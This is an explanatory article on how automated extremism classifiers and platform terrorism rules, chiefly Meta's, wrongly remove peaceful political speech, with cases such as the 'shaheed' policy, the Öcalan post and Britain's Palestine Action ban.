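# How automated extremism moderation flags peaceful political dissent

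## What extremism classifiers do and how peaceful speech gets caught

An extremism classifier is a model that scores how likely a post is to break a rule on terrorism or violent extremism. Large platforms such as Facebook and YouTube run these models on user uploads, alongside older tools that recognise copies of known propaganda. The systems catch a great deal of terrorist material, but they also take down posts from people with no connection to terrorism, including demonstrators, mourners, journalists, opposition parties and archivists who collect evidence of war crimes. Removing permitted material is called over-enforcement, and failing to act on material that breaks the rules is called under-enforcement.

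Platforms automate the work mainly because of its volume. *Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Identify Terrorist Content Online* (Macdonald, Mattheis and Wells) reports that more than 500 hours of video are uploaded to YouTube every minute, and that Facebook removed over 56 million items of terrorist propaganda in 2022. Platforms also need to act faster than any staff of human reviewers could. When a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, the live broadcast drew fewer than 200 views, but over the next 24 hours Facebook blocked 1.2 million copies at upload and took down another 300,000 that had got through. Automated moderation still misses plenty. *AI-led Content Moderation Tools* (Das, 2026) describes Canadian far-right accounts that post openly on the major platforms, and cites a comment that stops just short of an explicit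 threat by asking when "we can start shooting our enemies".

### From fingerprints to language models

Automated detection of terrorist material began with finding copies of material already banned. In December 2016, Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Microsoft agreed to share hashes, short strings of data that serve as fingerprints of banned images and videos (Fortune, 2016). The project became the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body. GIFCT (2018) counted 88,000 hashes in June 2018, and its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) puts the figure at about 2.4 million. At first, members could add only material from groups on the United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State (ISIS). They can now also add attackers' livestreams and manifestos, and most entries carry a label for the kind of behaviour involved. About 76 per cent of these labels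 concern glorification of terrorist acts, which takes more interpretation to recognise than a group's logo does.

Software that assesses new material, rather than detecting copies, came into public view in June 2017. Bickert and Fishman (2017), in *Hard Questions*, gave Facebook's first public account of its use of AI against terrorism, and Google's *Four steps we’re taking today to fight terrorism online* promised new "content classifiers" for YouTube. At first, YouTube's models only passed videos to human reviewers, according to *An update on our commitment to fight violent extremist content online* (2017). Bickert and Fishman (2018), in *Hard Questions*, described a Facebook tool that scored posts for support of ISIS or al-Qaeda and removed those with very high scores without human review.

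The 2020 pandemic sped this up. York and McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, recall in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026) that platforms rapidly adopted automated processes in the pandemic's first weeks. EFF argued at the time that these should be temporary. It now regards them as permanent, though it grants that they can spare human reviewers some horrific material. By 2023, most removals on Facebook and Instagram were automatic, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023).

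In January 2025 Meta changed its approach to moderation mistakes. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would require much higher confidence before its filters took content down, and the company disclosed that it had begun using large language models for a second review of some cases. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta announces a phased move to "AI-first enforcement" that would take much of the work away from outside review firms over the next few years.

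### One post through the pipeline

In a hypothetical case, a student uploads a photograph of a funeral march for a demonstrator. Someone in the crowd is carrying the flag of a banned armed group. The Arabic caption calls the dead man a *shaheed*, usually translated into English as "martyr", and gives the time of a protest on Friday.

The platform first computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the photograph and compares it with the hashes of banned items in its matching bank. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so a trivial edit defeats it. After the Christchurch attack, more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video circulated. Platforms therefore favour perceptual hashes, which are similar for images that look alike. Neither kind of hash contains information about the caption. If a propaganda channel had used the same photograph earlier and a reviewer had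 added it to the bank, the student's copy would match.

Platforms handle matches differently. Under GIFCT's arrangements, a company that finds a match in the shared database sends the item to a reviewer and applies its own policy, so a match alone does not remove anything. Facebook's internal matching, as Bickert and Fishman described it in 2017, could stop an upload before anyone saw it. Some platforms also check text against keyword lists, which are cruder, and *shaheed* is an obvious candidate for such a list.

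If nothing matches, the classifier gives its prediction as a score, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that separate software then decides whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer. That software compares the score with one or more thresholds, the levels above which it acts. If human review starts at 0.7 and automatic deletion at 0.95, the student's post joins the review queue. If the deletion threshold were 0.8 instead, the system would delete the post within moments.

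A reviewer who does see the post can clear it or remove it, and platforms train later versions of the model on these decisions. If the post comes down, the student can appeal. Facebook held back automatic removals for terrorism until it had extended appeals to cover them, because it expected both people and software to make some mistakes. Even a successful appeal can come too late, as when the photograph is restored on Saturday and the protest was on Friday.

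### Learning from examples, or from a written rule

To build a classifier, engineers collect a large number of posts and have people label each one as violating or permitted. They set some of the posts aside for testing. A training algorithm uses the rest to repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. Engineers then run the model on the test posts to estimate how it will do on posts that weren't used in training.

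The written rule affects the model only through the labels on its training examples, and the model can use any feature that distinguishes violating posts from permitted ones. Facebook trained its early text classifier on posts it had already removed for praising or supporting groups such as ISIS. In a collection like that, the group's name and its followers' vocabulary correlate with the label "violating". Unless the permitted examples include many news reports and obituaries that use the same words, the classifier is unlikely to learn to distinguish supporting a group from mentioning it.

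Good labels are also scarce. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the process at Meta, where policy staff label a few hundred examples, training expert reviewers takes a couple of months, and the trained reviewers then produce a few hundred labels a week.

A language model can work from the rule itself. In the set-up that Liu and colleagues use, the model receives an instruction, the text of the policy and the post, and returns its reasoning, a verdict and a probability. The system flags the post when

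P(violation | instruction, policy, post) ≥ τ

where τ is the threshold, which engineers tune on a separate set of labelled posts. The attraction is that a platform can change the rule by editing a document, without collecting thousands of new examples.

The level of detail in that document affects how much a model flags. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on posts from the social network Bluesky. Given only short descriptions of each category, the models flagged far more than human annotators did. Adding each rule's scope and exceptions roughly halved the flagging. At best, showing the models past decisions instead of rules worked about equally well, but it cost more. The rules covered categories such as sexual content, threats and intolerance, not terrorism specifically, so the result applies only partly here. Models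 may also fail to follow the policy they are given. *LPG* (2026), a paper on making such models faster, reports that models reasoning freely tend to process the policy only superficially and fall back on notions of "unsafe" from their earlier training.

### Counting the errors

The Bluesky study also supplies realistic numbers for the basic error measures. Its annotators judged 2.7 per cent of randomly chosen posts to break the rules. Scaled to 1,000 posts, the published rates for the best model, Google's Gemini 3.5, come to roughly these counts:

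| | Breaks the rules | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 15 | 33 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 958 | 967 |
| Total | 27 | 973 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all posts that break the rules before any filtering (here, 27 in 1,000). Recall is the share of violating posts that the system catches (18 of 27, or 67 per cent). The system also flags 15 permitted posts, which are false positives. The false positive rate is the share of permitted posts that it flags (15 of 973, or about 1.5 per cent). Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules (18 of 33, or 55 per cent).

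A system can leave more than 98 per cent of permitted posts alone and still be wrong about nearly half the posts it flags. Terrorist content is rarer on large platforms than rule-breaking in general, so at the same false positive rate, an even larger share of flags would be wrong. By contrast, Bluesky's own moderation service flagged no permitted posts in the random sample but caught only 12 per cent of the violating ones.

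Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure here, because the model in the table scores 97.6 per cent and a system that flagged nothing would score 97.3. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, warns that a platform could call a classifier "99% accurate" and mean any of several measures. Leaked Facebook documents contain a similarly ambiguous statement, that algorithms for detecting terrorist content "incorrectly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77 percent of the time". If this is a false positive rate, the algorithms deleted about three quarters of all peaceful Arabic posts, which is hard to believe. It more probably means that 77 per cent of the deletions examined were mistaken, which is still a dreadful precision of 23 per cent.

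### Why peaceful posts resemble extremist ones

Whether rules on terrorist content apply to a text often depends on why someone published it. The European Union's regulation exempts material that people publish for education, journalism, art, research or countering terrorism, as well as "polemic or controversial views in the course of public debate". Purpose is hard to infer from a short text. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* gives an example in which a speaker jokingly vows to kill whoever leaves them with the dirty dishes again, and ToxicBERT, a model that detects abusive language, flags it as a real threat. Purpose is even harder to infer from political speech, because dissenters and extremists often talk about the same events in the same words.

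Vocabulary is the clearest example. *Shaheed* has several meanings in Arabic, and Meta told its Oversight Board, the body that reviews its decisions, that no other word led to more moderation on its platforms. Names are also a problem because people have to name an armed group to report on it or denounce it. Symbols can appear in the background of an image, as in the student's photograph. Bickert and Fishman conceded in 2017 that a picture of an armed man with an ISIS flag might be recruiting material or part of a news story. They added that some of the most effective criticism of such groups reuses their own propaganda.

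Google observed that a video of an attack may be news when the BBC broadcasts it and glorification when someone else uploads it. Mistakes about violent footage are especially serious because people documenting a war rely on it as evidence. Syrian Archive, a group that preserves such recordings, found in April 2019 that 13 per cent of its archived videos were no longer publicly available. According to Kayyali, the group has helped to get more than 650,000 items restored across platforms. Posts in minority languages are also at risk of being wrongly flagged, since the model has had few examples of ordinary usage to learn from.

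Extremism is a broader category than terrorism, which brings it closer to normal politics. *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (2025) tested a classifier on quotations from terrorists, extremists and political centrists. It detected 97 per cent of the terrorist quotations but 81 per cent of the extremist ones, and the paper notes that catching all the extremist quotations would bring in a high proportion of false positives. An opposition movement that calls a government illegitimate and urges people to protest in the streets falls in the range where those false positives would occur.

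### Three causes of wrongful removal

Suppose the student's photograph comes down. Any of three things may have gone wrong, and the post looks identical in each.

The classifier may have misapplied the rule. For example, if the platform bans praise of armed groups, the classifier may have given the post a high score because of the flag and the word *shaheed*. The platform can fix the system with better labels, a different threshold, and tests that include posts about mourning and protest. An appeal should succeed because a reviewer who applies the rule correctly will find no praise.

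The rule itself may also forbid peaceful speech. If a platform bans every image of a group's flag, with no exception for news or funerals, then software that removes a news photograph of the flag is working as intended, and the reviewer will uphold the removal. A more accurate model would remove more of these photographs. The remedy is to rewrite the category definition, which is the written rule for what counts as a violation. People disagree about what that definition should cover. *Beyond the pale* (2026), a study of extremist text in the training data of language models, used several rival definitions, one of which covers political expression "not acceptable to the more moderate mainstream of political life".

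Peaceful speech can also get caught when a government lists its opponents as terrorists. For example, it might put the student union behind the march on its designation list, the official list of terrorist groups, although the union has never used or urged violence. A platform that accurately applies a sensible rule against promoting terrorist groups would then remove the notice of the protest. The error is in the list, so retraining the model or redrafting the rule won't help. Fixing it takes a court, a delisting procedure, or a platform willing to decide for itself whose lists it will enforce.

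Precision and the false positive rate compare the system's output with the rule as written, so only the software's misclassifications count as errors. Correctly enforcing a ban on a peaceful union therefore counts as a success. The causes can also reinforce one another. Removals under an overbroad rule or a government's list become training labels, and a classifier trained on them may keep flagging similar posts after the platform narrows the rule, until someone relabels the old examples.

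## Writing the category: definitions of terrorism and lists of banned groups

Before anyone labels a post or trains a classifier, a platform has to decide what to ban. It can prohibit conduct, such as planning attacks or urging others to commit them. Or it can compile a designation list of groups and people and restrict what users say about them.

A list of banned groups is easier to apply than a rule about conduct, because reviewers can check a name against the list without working out whether the group is violent. But a list affects peaceful speech that mentions a listed group, and it misses violent groups that nobody has listed yet. A conduct rule covers an unknown attacker's manifesto but not a post that merely names a banned group, though reviewers have to judge the purpose of each post.

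Lists also change for reasons unrelated to online posts. In February 2025 the US government designated eight Latin American criminal groups, including six Mexican cartels, as foreign terrorist organisations. GNET's *Neither Terrorist nor Criminal* (2026), an article from a research network on extremism and technology, notes that a designation identifies organisations to watch but does not describe their content, and argues that platforms should rely more on behaviour. York writes in Verfassungsblog's *The moderation of extremist content is prone to error, causing real-world harm* (2022) that no definition of terrorism is accepted worldwide and that the American, European and United Nations lists differ substantially.

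### Who fits the definitions

A list of banned groups also needs a definition, because someone has to decide which groups belong on it. Meta's published rule, *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, contains several definitions. A group must meet all four clauses of one to count as a terrorist organisation, but only one of three clauses to count as a "violent non-state actor". The table applies both definitions to a party that campaigns peacefully for independence and to a union whose strike shuts down a city's waterworks.

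| Clause, in summary | Separatist party | Striking union |
|---|---|---|
| **Terrorist organisation (all clauses)** | | |
| Commits, advocates or substantially supports planned violence | No | No |
| The violence seriously harms civilians, or is meant to, or damages property in a way linked to such harm | No | No |
| Aims to coerce, intimidate or influence a population, a government or an international body | Yes | Yes |
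| Has a political, religious or ideological goal | Yes | Perhaps |
| **Violent non-state actor (any clause)** | | |
| Repeatedly attacks state forces or armed groups in a conflict, without targeting civilians | No | No |
| Deprives communities of critical infrastructure or natural resources | No | Yes |
| Repeatedly attacks infrastructure to cause major damage, without serious harm to people | No | No |

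The clauses about influence and political goals describe almost any political party. Only the violence clauses exclude the separatists, so broadening those clauses to cover "disruption", for example, would include a great deal of peaceful political activity. The words "advocates" and "substantially supports" already extend the definition to a party that has no fighters of its own but defends an armed wing.

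The union fits the second definition because the clause about infrastructure doesn't mention violence. Meta introduces this category as groups fighting state or military forces, so its staff would probably read the clause more narrowly. Meta's list is secret, but a union would be a surprising entry. Still, a person or language model applying the clause alone would find no exemption for strikes. If Meta did list the union, it would close the union's page and remove appeals for the strike fund.

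Definitions of extremism may leave out violence. Under the "moderate mainstream" definition in *Beyond the pale*, even peaceful separatists would count as extremists wherever most voters strongly opposed independence.

### Praise, support and representation

Meta uses its definitions to decide which groups to list, and then judges users' posts by how they relate to a listed group. Terrorist, hate and criminal organisations go into Tier 1, which has the stricter rules. Violent non-state actors and some groups that prepare or advocate violence go into Tier 2.

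The current rule bans glorification, support and representation of listed groups. Glorification means defending a group's violence or hate as justified, celebrating it as an achievement, or expressing a wish to join the group. Support includes recruiting for a group and sending it money or goods. For Tier 1 groups, support also includes passing on official statements, so a post that quotes one breaks the rule unless its caption reports, discusses or condemns the statement. Representation means claiming to be a member of a group or running a page for it.

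Under the standard, these bans "do not proscribe peaceful advocacy for particular political outcomes". It allows news reporting, neutral discussion, condemnation and discussion of listed people's human rights, but Meta removes posts by default if users don't make their purpose clear. One of its examples of glorification is a claim that Hizbul Mujahideen, a militant group, "is winning the war for a free and independent Kashmir". The standard would allow a supporter of independence to call for "a free and independent Kashmir", but not to claim that the group is winning a war for it.

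The rule used to be broader. Until June 2021, the public version banned "praise" and "support" without defining either. Meta then defined praise to include speaking positively about a listed group, giving it a sense of achievement, legitimising its cause or aligning oneself with its ideology. Under that definition, a Gaza resident who wrote that the authorities had repaired the water mains quickly would have been praising Hamas, which governed Gaza and which Meta lists in Tier 1.

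The Intercept (2023) reported in August that Meta had circulated new wording internally that replaced "praise" with "glorification" and left more room for social and political discourse. The change to the ban took effect publicly on 29 December. Meta (2024) later explained that people had told it the old definition was too broad. The post about water mains would no longer count as glorification, because it doesn't concern violence or hate. But Meta could still remove it, because for Tier 1 groups it also removes "unclear references", which include positive remarks that don't glorify violence. The advertising version of Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* still bars advertisers from praising anyone on the list.

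The exceptions protect a post only if the reviewer recognises that they apply. Clio and the Contemporary's *From Counterterrorism to Content Moderation* (2026) describes a post that Meta removed from Raya FM, a Palestinian radio station. The post reported that Hamas's armed wing had claimed responsibility for rocket fire on four Israeli towns "in response to Israeli aggression". Meta's own example of permitted news is a report that al-Shabab, a Somali armed group, has claimed responsibility for an attack. The phrase about aggression is the most likely reason the post was treated differently. A strict reviewer could read it as justifying the attack, while a journalist would consider it part of the claim being reported.

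### How American lists enter the rule

The US State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations predates the attacks of September 2001. According to Clio and the Contemporary, President George W. Bush added a list of specially designated global terrorists after the attacks. Meta puts everyone on either list into Tier 1. Meta (2023) told the Oversight Board that its own list also covers prominent members of designated groups.

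Meta adds its own names to those on the US government's lists. It will consider delisting a group only if the group isn't on the US terrorism or drug kingpin lists, no longer engages in violence or hate, and isn't a symbol of either. A group on either US list that gives up violence therefore stays on Meta's list until the US government removes it. In 2022 Meta designated fewer than 1,000 entities and used its delisting process fewer than ten times.

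Platforms face legal pressure from a US law against giving "material support" or resources to foreign terrorist organisations. An American platform that hosted a listed group's page might be providing it with a resource. But York explains in her Verfassungsblog article that hosting a group is legally different from letting other people discuss it. US platforms can't host Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which is under sanctions, but no law stops individuals from debating its merits. Platforms therefore have a clearer legal basis for banning group accounts and fundraising than for banning what unaffiliated users say.

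Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) to review its conduct during the May 2021 violence in Israel and Palestine. BSR's 2022 report found that terrorism designations around the world focus disproportionately on people and organisations that identify as Muslim. Meta's list of banned groups was therefore more likely to affect Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users, both when Meta enforced it correctly and when it made mistakes. Palestinians also had more reason to mention listed groups, since Hamas governed Gaza and some political candidates had ties to other groups on the list. Meta's rule had no exception for praising a group's work in government, and violations carried especially heavy penalties.

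BSR found no intentional bias. It had no data on how often Arabic and Hebrew posts broke the rules, so it couldn't say how much of the difference in enforcement was unjustified. But even perfect enforcement of the list would restrict what Palestinians could say about their own government more than it restricted Israelis. The report also describes failures to remove posts, including praise of Hamas and incitement against Israelis. It treats the weaknesses of Meta's Arabic classifiers as a separate problem.

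An employee of a Meta contractor added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags while copying from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. This hid the hashtag from search results when people were using it to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had just entered during prayers. The incident did not involve a classifier or a faulty designation.

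BSR asked Meta to consider limiting the policy to support and representation, but the current rule still bans glorification. Meta (2025) counts 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as complete and one as in progress, and plans no further action on the other four. One of those four called for Meta to tell users, with each strike, exactly how their post broke the rule.

### A prisoner and a lost exception

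Abdullah Öcalan helped found the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that the United States, the European Union and Turkey have designated as terrorist. Turkey has held him on the prison island of Imrali since 1999. On 25 January 2021, an Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Öcalan with the words "y'all ready for this conversation". In the caption, the user wrote that it was time to talk about ending Öcalan's isolation, and suggested hunger strikes, protests, legal action, op-eds, reading groups and memes. The user didn't call for his release, mention the PKK or endorse violence.

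According to the Oversight Board's *Öcalan's isolation* (2021), Facebook's software then flagged the post, and on 12 February a moderator removed it as a call to support Öcalan and the PKK. When the user appealed, Facebook replied that the pandemic had left it without the capacity for a review. A second moderator reviewed the post anyway and agreed with the removal. The user then took the case to the Board.

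While Facebook was preparing its defence, it found that its own guidance permitted the post. In 2017, partly because of international concern about Öcalan's treatment, the company had told moderators to allow discussion of a listed person's conditions of confinement. It failed to carry this guidance over when it changed review systems in 2018. The text remained in a training annex where moderators were unlikely to find it. Facebook restored the post on 23 April 2021, but said it could not feasibly determine how many other posts it had removed while the guidance was missing.

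The Board thought the removal was wrong even without the lost guidance, because debating solitary confinement does not advance the PKK's violence. But the moderators' error is understandable, because their instructions defined a call to action as directing people to do something to further a listed organisation "or its cause", and a campaign on behalf of the PKK's founder could seem to fit. The fault lay mostly in the rule, which used the broad word "cause" and had lost an exception it needed.

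Facebook had never published the exception, which made its loss harder to notice and meant that users couldn't cite it when Facebook removed their posts. The Board's twelve recommendations included restoring the guidance, stating publicly what "support" excludes and checking whether Facebook's classifiers had learned from the wrongful removals. The published rule now allows discussion of listed people's human rights, provided the post doesn't also glorify or support the group.

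### The rule on "shaheed"

For years Meta treated *shaheed* as praise whenever it referred to a listed person. Meta took the word to mean "martyr", although people also use it for victims of accidents, wars and terrorist attacks. The exceptions for news and neutral discussion didn't apply to such uses, and a violation brought a severe strike. Meta began to reconsider the policy in 2020, failed to settle on an alternative, and asked the Oversight Board for advice in February 2023.

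The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (2024) gives examples of what the ban covered. Meta would remove a government press release that used the word when confirming a listed person's death, or a human rights defender's account that used it when describing a listed person's summary execution. It would also remove a resident's complaint about potholes on a road named after a listed person if the road's name included the word.

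Meta proposed three options: keep the ban, allow the word where an existing exception applied and nothing suggested violence, or allow it unless the post contained another violation or one of six "signals of violence". The Board chose a version of the last option with only three signals: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent to carry or use one (or advocacy of doing so), and a reference to an attack that Meta has designated. It rejected "military language" and references to arson, looting or property damage as too broad. It also wanted the exceptions for news, neutral discussion and condemnation to apply even when a signal was present, because a news report of a militant's death may well show him armed.

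The Board had nearly finished when Hamas led the 7 October 2023 attacks on Israel. It delayed publication and commissioned a study of how people were using the word. Of more than 12,000 public posts, two supported Hamas. Nearly all the uses described Palestinian casualties in Gaza without mentioning a listed person or group. The study could include only posts that Meta had left up, so it doesn't show how many pro-Hamas posts Meta had already removed. It is good evidence that people mostly used the word during the war to mourn or report, but weaker evidence about posts that name listed people.

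Meta tested the three signals on real posts from several markets before accepting them. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) reports that they caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting speech disproportionately, but gives no figures. The Oversight Board counted five of its seven recommendations as accepted in full and two in part. Meta refused to publish how many groups are in each tier of its list or how well its classifiers perform in each language.

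Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) cites an evaluation by the Board's data team, which found that the number of daily posts containing *shaheed* and receiving over 50,000 views rose 19.5 per cent after the change. Some of that rise may reflect events rather than moderation, and the figure leaves out small accounts whose posts rarely get that many views. The Board said it would consider its main recommendation implemented when Meta added the three signals to its published standard, but as of October 2026 the standard mentioned neither the signals nor *shaheed*.

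The change affects the student's funeral photograph only if the dead man was on Meta's list. In that case, the old rule would have required removal because of the caption alone. The new rule allows the word if the post contains no signal of violence, although a moderator might still treat the armed group's flag as an unclear reference.

### The case for broad rules

People who favour broad rules argue that extremists adapt to narrow ones. If a platform bans only open praise of an attack, its admirers can call the attacker a *shaheed* and rely on their audience to understand. Some members of the Oversight Board wanted to keep the ban because terrorist groups do use the word to honour killers and attract recruits. *Meta's Oversight Board Loosens Policy Regulating Glorification of Violence*, by CyberWell, a campaign group critical of the change, cites a submission backed by 300 posts that its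 analysts had vetted. Such a sample can show that coded praise exists, but the harm a ban does depends on how rare that praise is among all the posts it removes.

The Board found individual cases that linked a desire for martyrdom to violence, but no research showing that use of the word causes violence. Other dissenting members saw the lack of data on both the harm and the over-enforcement as a reason to err on the side of safety. That argument would be more persuasive if the data could not be obtained, but Meta is in the best position to measure over-enforcement and has declined to share the results by language.

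Legal risk is a good reason to keep listed groups from running accounts or raising money, but a weaker reason to police other people's opinions of them. Meta's decision to drop the blanket ban on *shaheed* suggests it didn't think US law required one. Still, the legal boundary is too unclear for a cautious company to ignore, and BSR recommended public research into how the idea of material support should apply to social media.

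Broad rules are also quick to apply. Meta told the Board that checking first for an exception would require much more human review and produce many more errors. This is a valid objection to rules that depend on working out a user's purpose, but a rule can be simple without being broad. A reviewer can check for a weapon in a picture almost as quickly as for a word in a caption. Bright-line bans also lead to the removal of posts they weren't meant to cover. The Board warned that treating *shaheed* as a violation led to wrongful removals even when the dead person wasn't listed, because it discouraged attention to context.

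### A definition with its exclusions written in

The draft rule below is an illustration, not any platform's actual rule. It bans conduct, uses government lists only as evidence, and reverses Meta's default for unclear posts. It would therefore leave up some coded praise that a broader rule would remove. A platform would need a separate rule for closing accounts and blocking fundraising where the law requires it.

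> A post promotes terrorism if it urges, threatens or gives practical help with violence against civilians for a political, religious or ideological purpose, if it defends or celebrates such violence, or if it recruits, raises money or speaks on behalf of a group that plans or commits it. A government's designation of a group is evidence that the group commits such violence, but is not enough by itself. Even if a post names a listed group, shows its flag or quotes it, the post does not violate this rule by calling for independence, a boycott or a change of government, or by organising a peaceful protest or a strike, including one that disrupts public services. The same applies to reporting, documenting, studying, satirising or condemning violence, and to discussing the trial, treatment or rights of any prisoner. A post may also mourn the dead, including with words such as *shaheed* or "martyr",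 if it does not celebrate an attack, and may judge how a listed group governs, favourably or not, if it does not defend the group's violence. If a post's meaning is unclear, it stays up and goes to a reviewer who knows the language and the local context.

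## When governments list their opponents as extremists

The draft rule treats a government's designation as evidence and leaves the final judgement to the platform, but platforms are often not free to make that judgement. Where supporting a listed group is a crime, a government can make lawful posts illegal by listing the group they support, and a classifier that enforces the list accurately will remove them.

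A classifier's measured accuracy can improve when a government lists peaceful opponents as extremists. Suppose a platform handles a million posts, of which 1,000 break its rule against supporting listed groups. Its classifier catches 90 per cent of violating posts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of permitted ones. The government then lists a popular opposition movement that has never used violence, which turns another 6,000 posts into violations. If engineers update the classifier and its error rates stay the same, the share of flagged posts that break the rule rises from about 47 to 86 per cent.

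| | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rule | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Violating posts flagged | 900 | 6,300 |
| Permitted posts flagged | 999 | 993 |
| Precision | 47% | 86% |

After the listing, 5,400 of the flagged posts are peaceful support for the movement. Precision nearly doubles because the base rate has risen sevenfold, so a company that relied on precision would think its system had improved.

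### How a listing reaches the software

Criminal law has the broadest effect. If one statute makes it an offence to support a listed group and another requires platforms to remove criminal content, each new name on the list adds to what platforms must remove. The government doesn't have to contact them about any particular post.

Governments also ask platforms to remove specific posts, accounts or apps, through courts, regulators or police units. The platform usually checks the item against its own rules first. If the item breaks those rules, the platform can remove it worldwide and record the removal as an ordinary rule violation. If it breaks only local law, the platform can hide it in that country. Meta publishes figures on these local restrictions, most recently with its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), and reports separately on requests from Turkish courts and agencies. Figures on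 local restrictions would exclude a post that a government reported but the platform removed under its own rules.

Sanctions restrict services rather than speech, and can bar a company from dealing with a listed person or group. Clio and the Contemporary notes that American terrorism sanctions also cover people who support those already listed. Sanctions unrelated to terrorism can lead a platform to remove an account too. In September 2025 the United States sanctioned three Palestinian human rights organisations, including Al-Haq, over their work with the International Criminal Court. YouTube deleted their channels, which held more than 700 videos, and told The Intercept that it was complying with sanctions law. These sanctions were not terrorism listings, and nothing suggests that a classifier chose the videos.

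A government can also scan the internet or people's phones itself, as the Russian and Chinese authorities do.

### Britain's ban on Palestine Action

Palestine Action is a British group that takes direct action against arms companies it links to Israel. The government banned it as a terrorist organisation in July 2025, after activists broke into an air force base and damaged two planes. According to *UK ban on Palestine Action is challenged at top court* (Tobin, 2026), the Home Office argues that the group's escalating actions, particularly a 2024 raid on the Israeli defence firm Elbit Systems, amounted to terrorism because they caused serious property damage. The Terrorism Act 2000 supports that argument, because it counts serious property damage as terrorism when the aim is to influence the government and advance a political cause. Meta's definition of a terrorist organisation would also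 require a link to serious harm to civilians.

Palestine Action's co-founder, Huda Ammori, argues that only one per cent of the group's activities could count as terrorist, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026). A government lawyer replied that it was not a "non-violent protest group", according to Al-Monitor's *UK government defends Palestine Action ban in Supreme Court* (2026). The High Court ruled the ban unlawful in February 2026. In June, five Court of Appeal judges overturned that ruling and called the ban a "justified and proportionate" interference with free expression, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Palestine Action proscription is lawful, Court of Appeal rules* (2026). The Supreme Court heard Ammori's appeal on 4 and 5 November and deferred its verdict, so the ban stands for now.

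The ban on Palestine Action also covers supporters who have never damaged anything, whatever the courts decide about the group itself. Tobin reports more than 3,600 arrests linked to support for the group between July 2025 and June 2026. That is over a third of all terrorism arrests in Britain since the September 2001 attacks. By early November the total had passed 4,000.

The same offences apply online. Good Law Project's *Palestine Action ban could unlock a new era of censorship* explains that the Online Safety Act requires platforms to remove "priority illegal content". This includes posts in which someone invites support for a banned group, or expresses a supportive opinion while being "reckless" about whether others will be encouraged to support it. A classifier can infer recklessness, which is a state of mind, only from the post and perhaps some account data. Good Law Project, which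 campaigns against the ban, adds that Palestine Action's generic name makes the offences harder to apply. A keyword filter for "Palestine action" could match an unrelated charity's notice for a "day of Palestine action".

There is little evidence of actual removals. In August 2025, Open Rights Group's *Implementation of Palestine Action proscription on social media* (2025), a letter from campaigners to platforms and the regulator Ofcom, warned that companies might misidentify lawful posts. By February 2026, Open Rights Group's *High Court ruling on Palestine Action ban and online censorship* (2026) alleged "an escalation in content removals" on Instagram, TikTok and X, and the use of algorithms to hide posts in solidarity with Palestinians. It gives no figures, so it is unclear how much platforms removed because of the ban, or whether software made the decisions.

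Ofcom replied to the earlier letter that it had given platforms detailed guidance on identifying illegal material and that they need not restrict legal content for adults, according to Arab News' *Pro-Palestine online content in UK risks censorship, rights groups warn*. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding civil unrest in Belfast* (2026) describes the regulator's job as checking companies' systems rather than telling them which posts to remove. This leaves the companies to judge what counts as support. They could get into trouble with the regulator for wrongly leaving a post up, but rarely do for wrongly removing one. Open Rights Group's *Palestine Action ruling* notes that users in Britain can appeal only to the platform.

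In the months after the High Court ruling, the ban remained in force pending the government's appeal. London's police stopped arresting people at protests for expressing support, although they continued to gather evidence, and the chief magistrate adjourned related cases. Open Rights Group complained that platforms had received no equivalent guidance. In its letter, the group asked whether platforms should keep removing supportive posts and whether they would have to restore those posts if the government lost its appeal.

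Automation is likely to increase. On 16 November 2026, Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026) recommended that certain services use hash matching to detect terrorism content, subject to parliamentary approval. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on software that detects a broader range of harms. The measure it announced on feeds concerns only children's, although campaigners had feared that platforms would demote suspected illegal posts in everyone's feeds. Ofcom is also preparing to use powers to require accredited detection technology, once ministers approve minimum standards of accuracy.

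There is also a case for stronger enforcement. Ofcom found evidence that illegal terrorist and hate content persists on some of the largest platforms, and it acted after attacks on Jewish people in Britain, including one at a Manchester synagogue. But the same legal category covers both material from violent groups and a placard supporting Palestine Action.

### American measures against "antifa"

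In September 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order designating "antifa" as a domestic terrorist organisation and describing it as a "militarist, anarchist enterprise" that seeks to overthrow the government through violence. A memorandum later that month, NSPM-7, again linked antifa ideology to domestic terrorism. The Intercept's *Facebook and Instagram Tighten Censorship Rules for Saying “Antifa”* (2026) reports critics' objection that antifa is a contraction of "antifascism", not the name of a group. It concedes that some adherents have damaged property at protests, but says that left-wing violence in the United States is rare compared with violence by right-wing extremists and militias.

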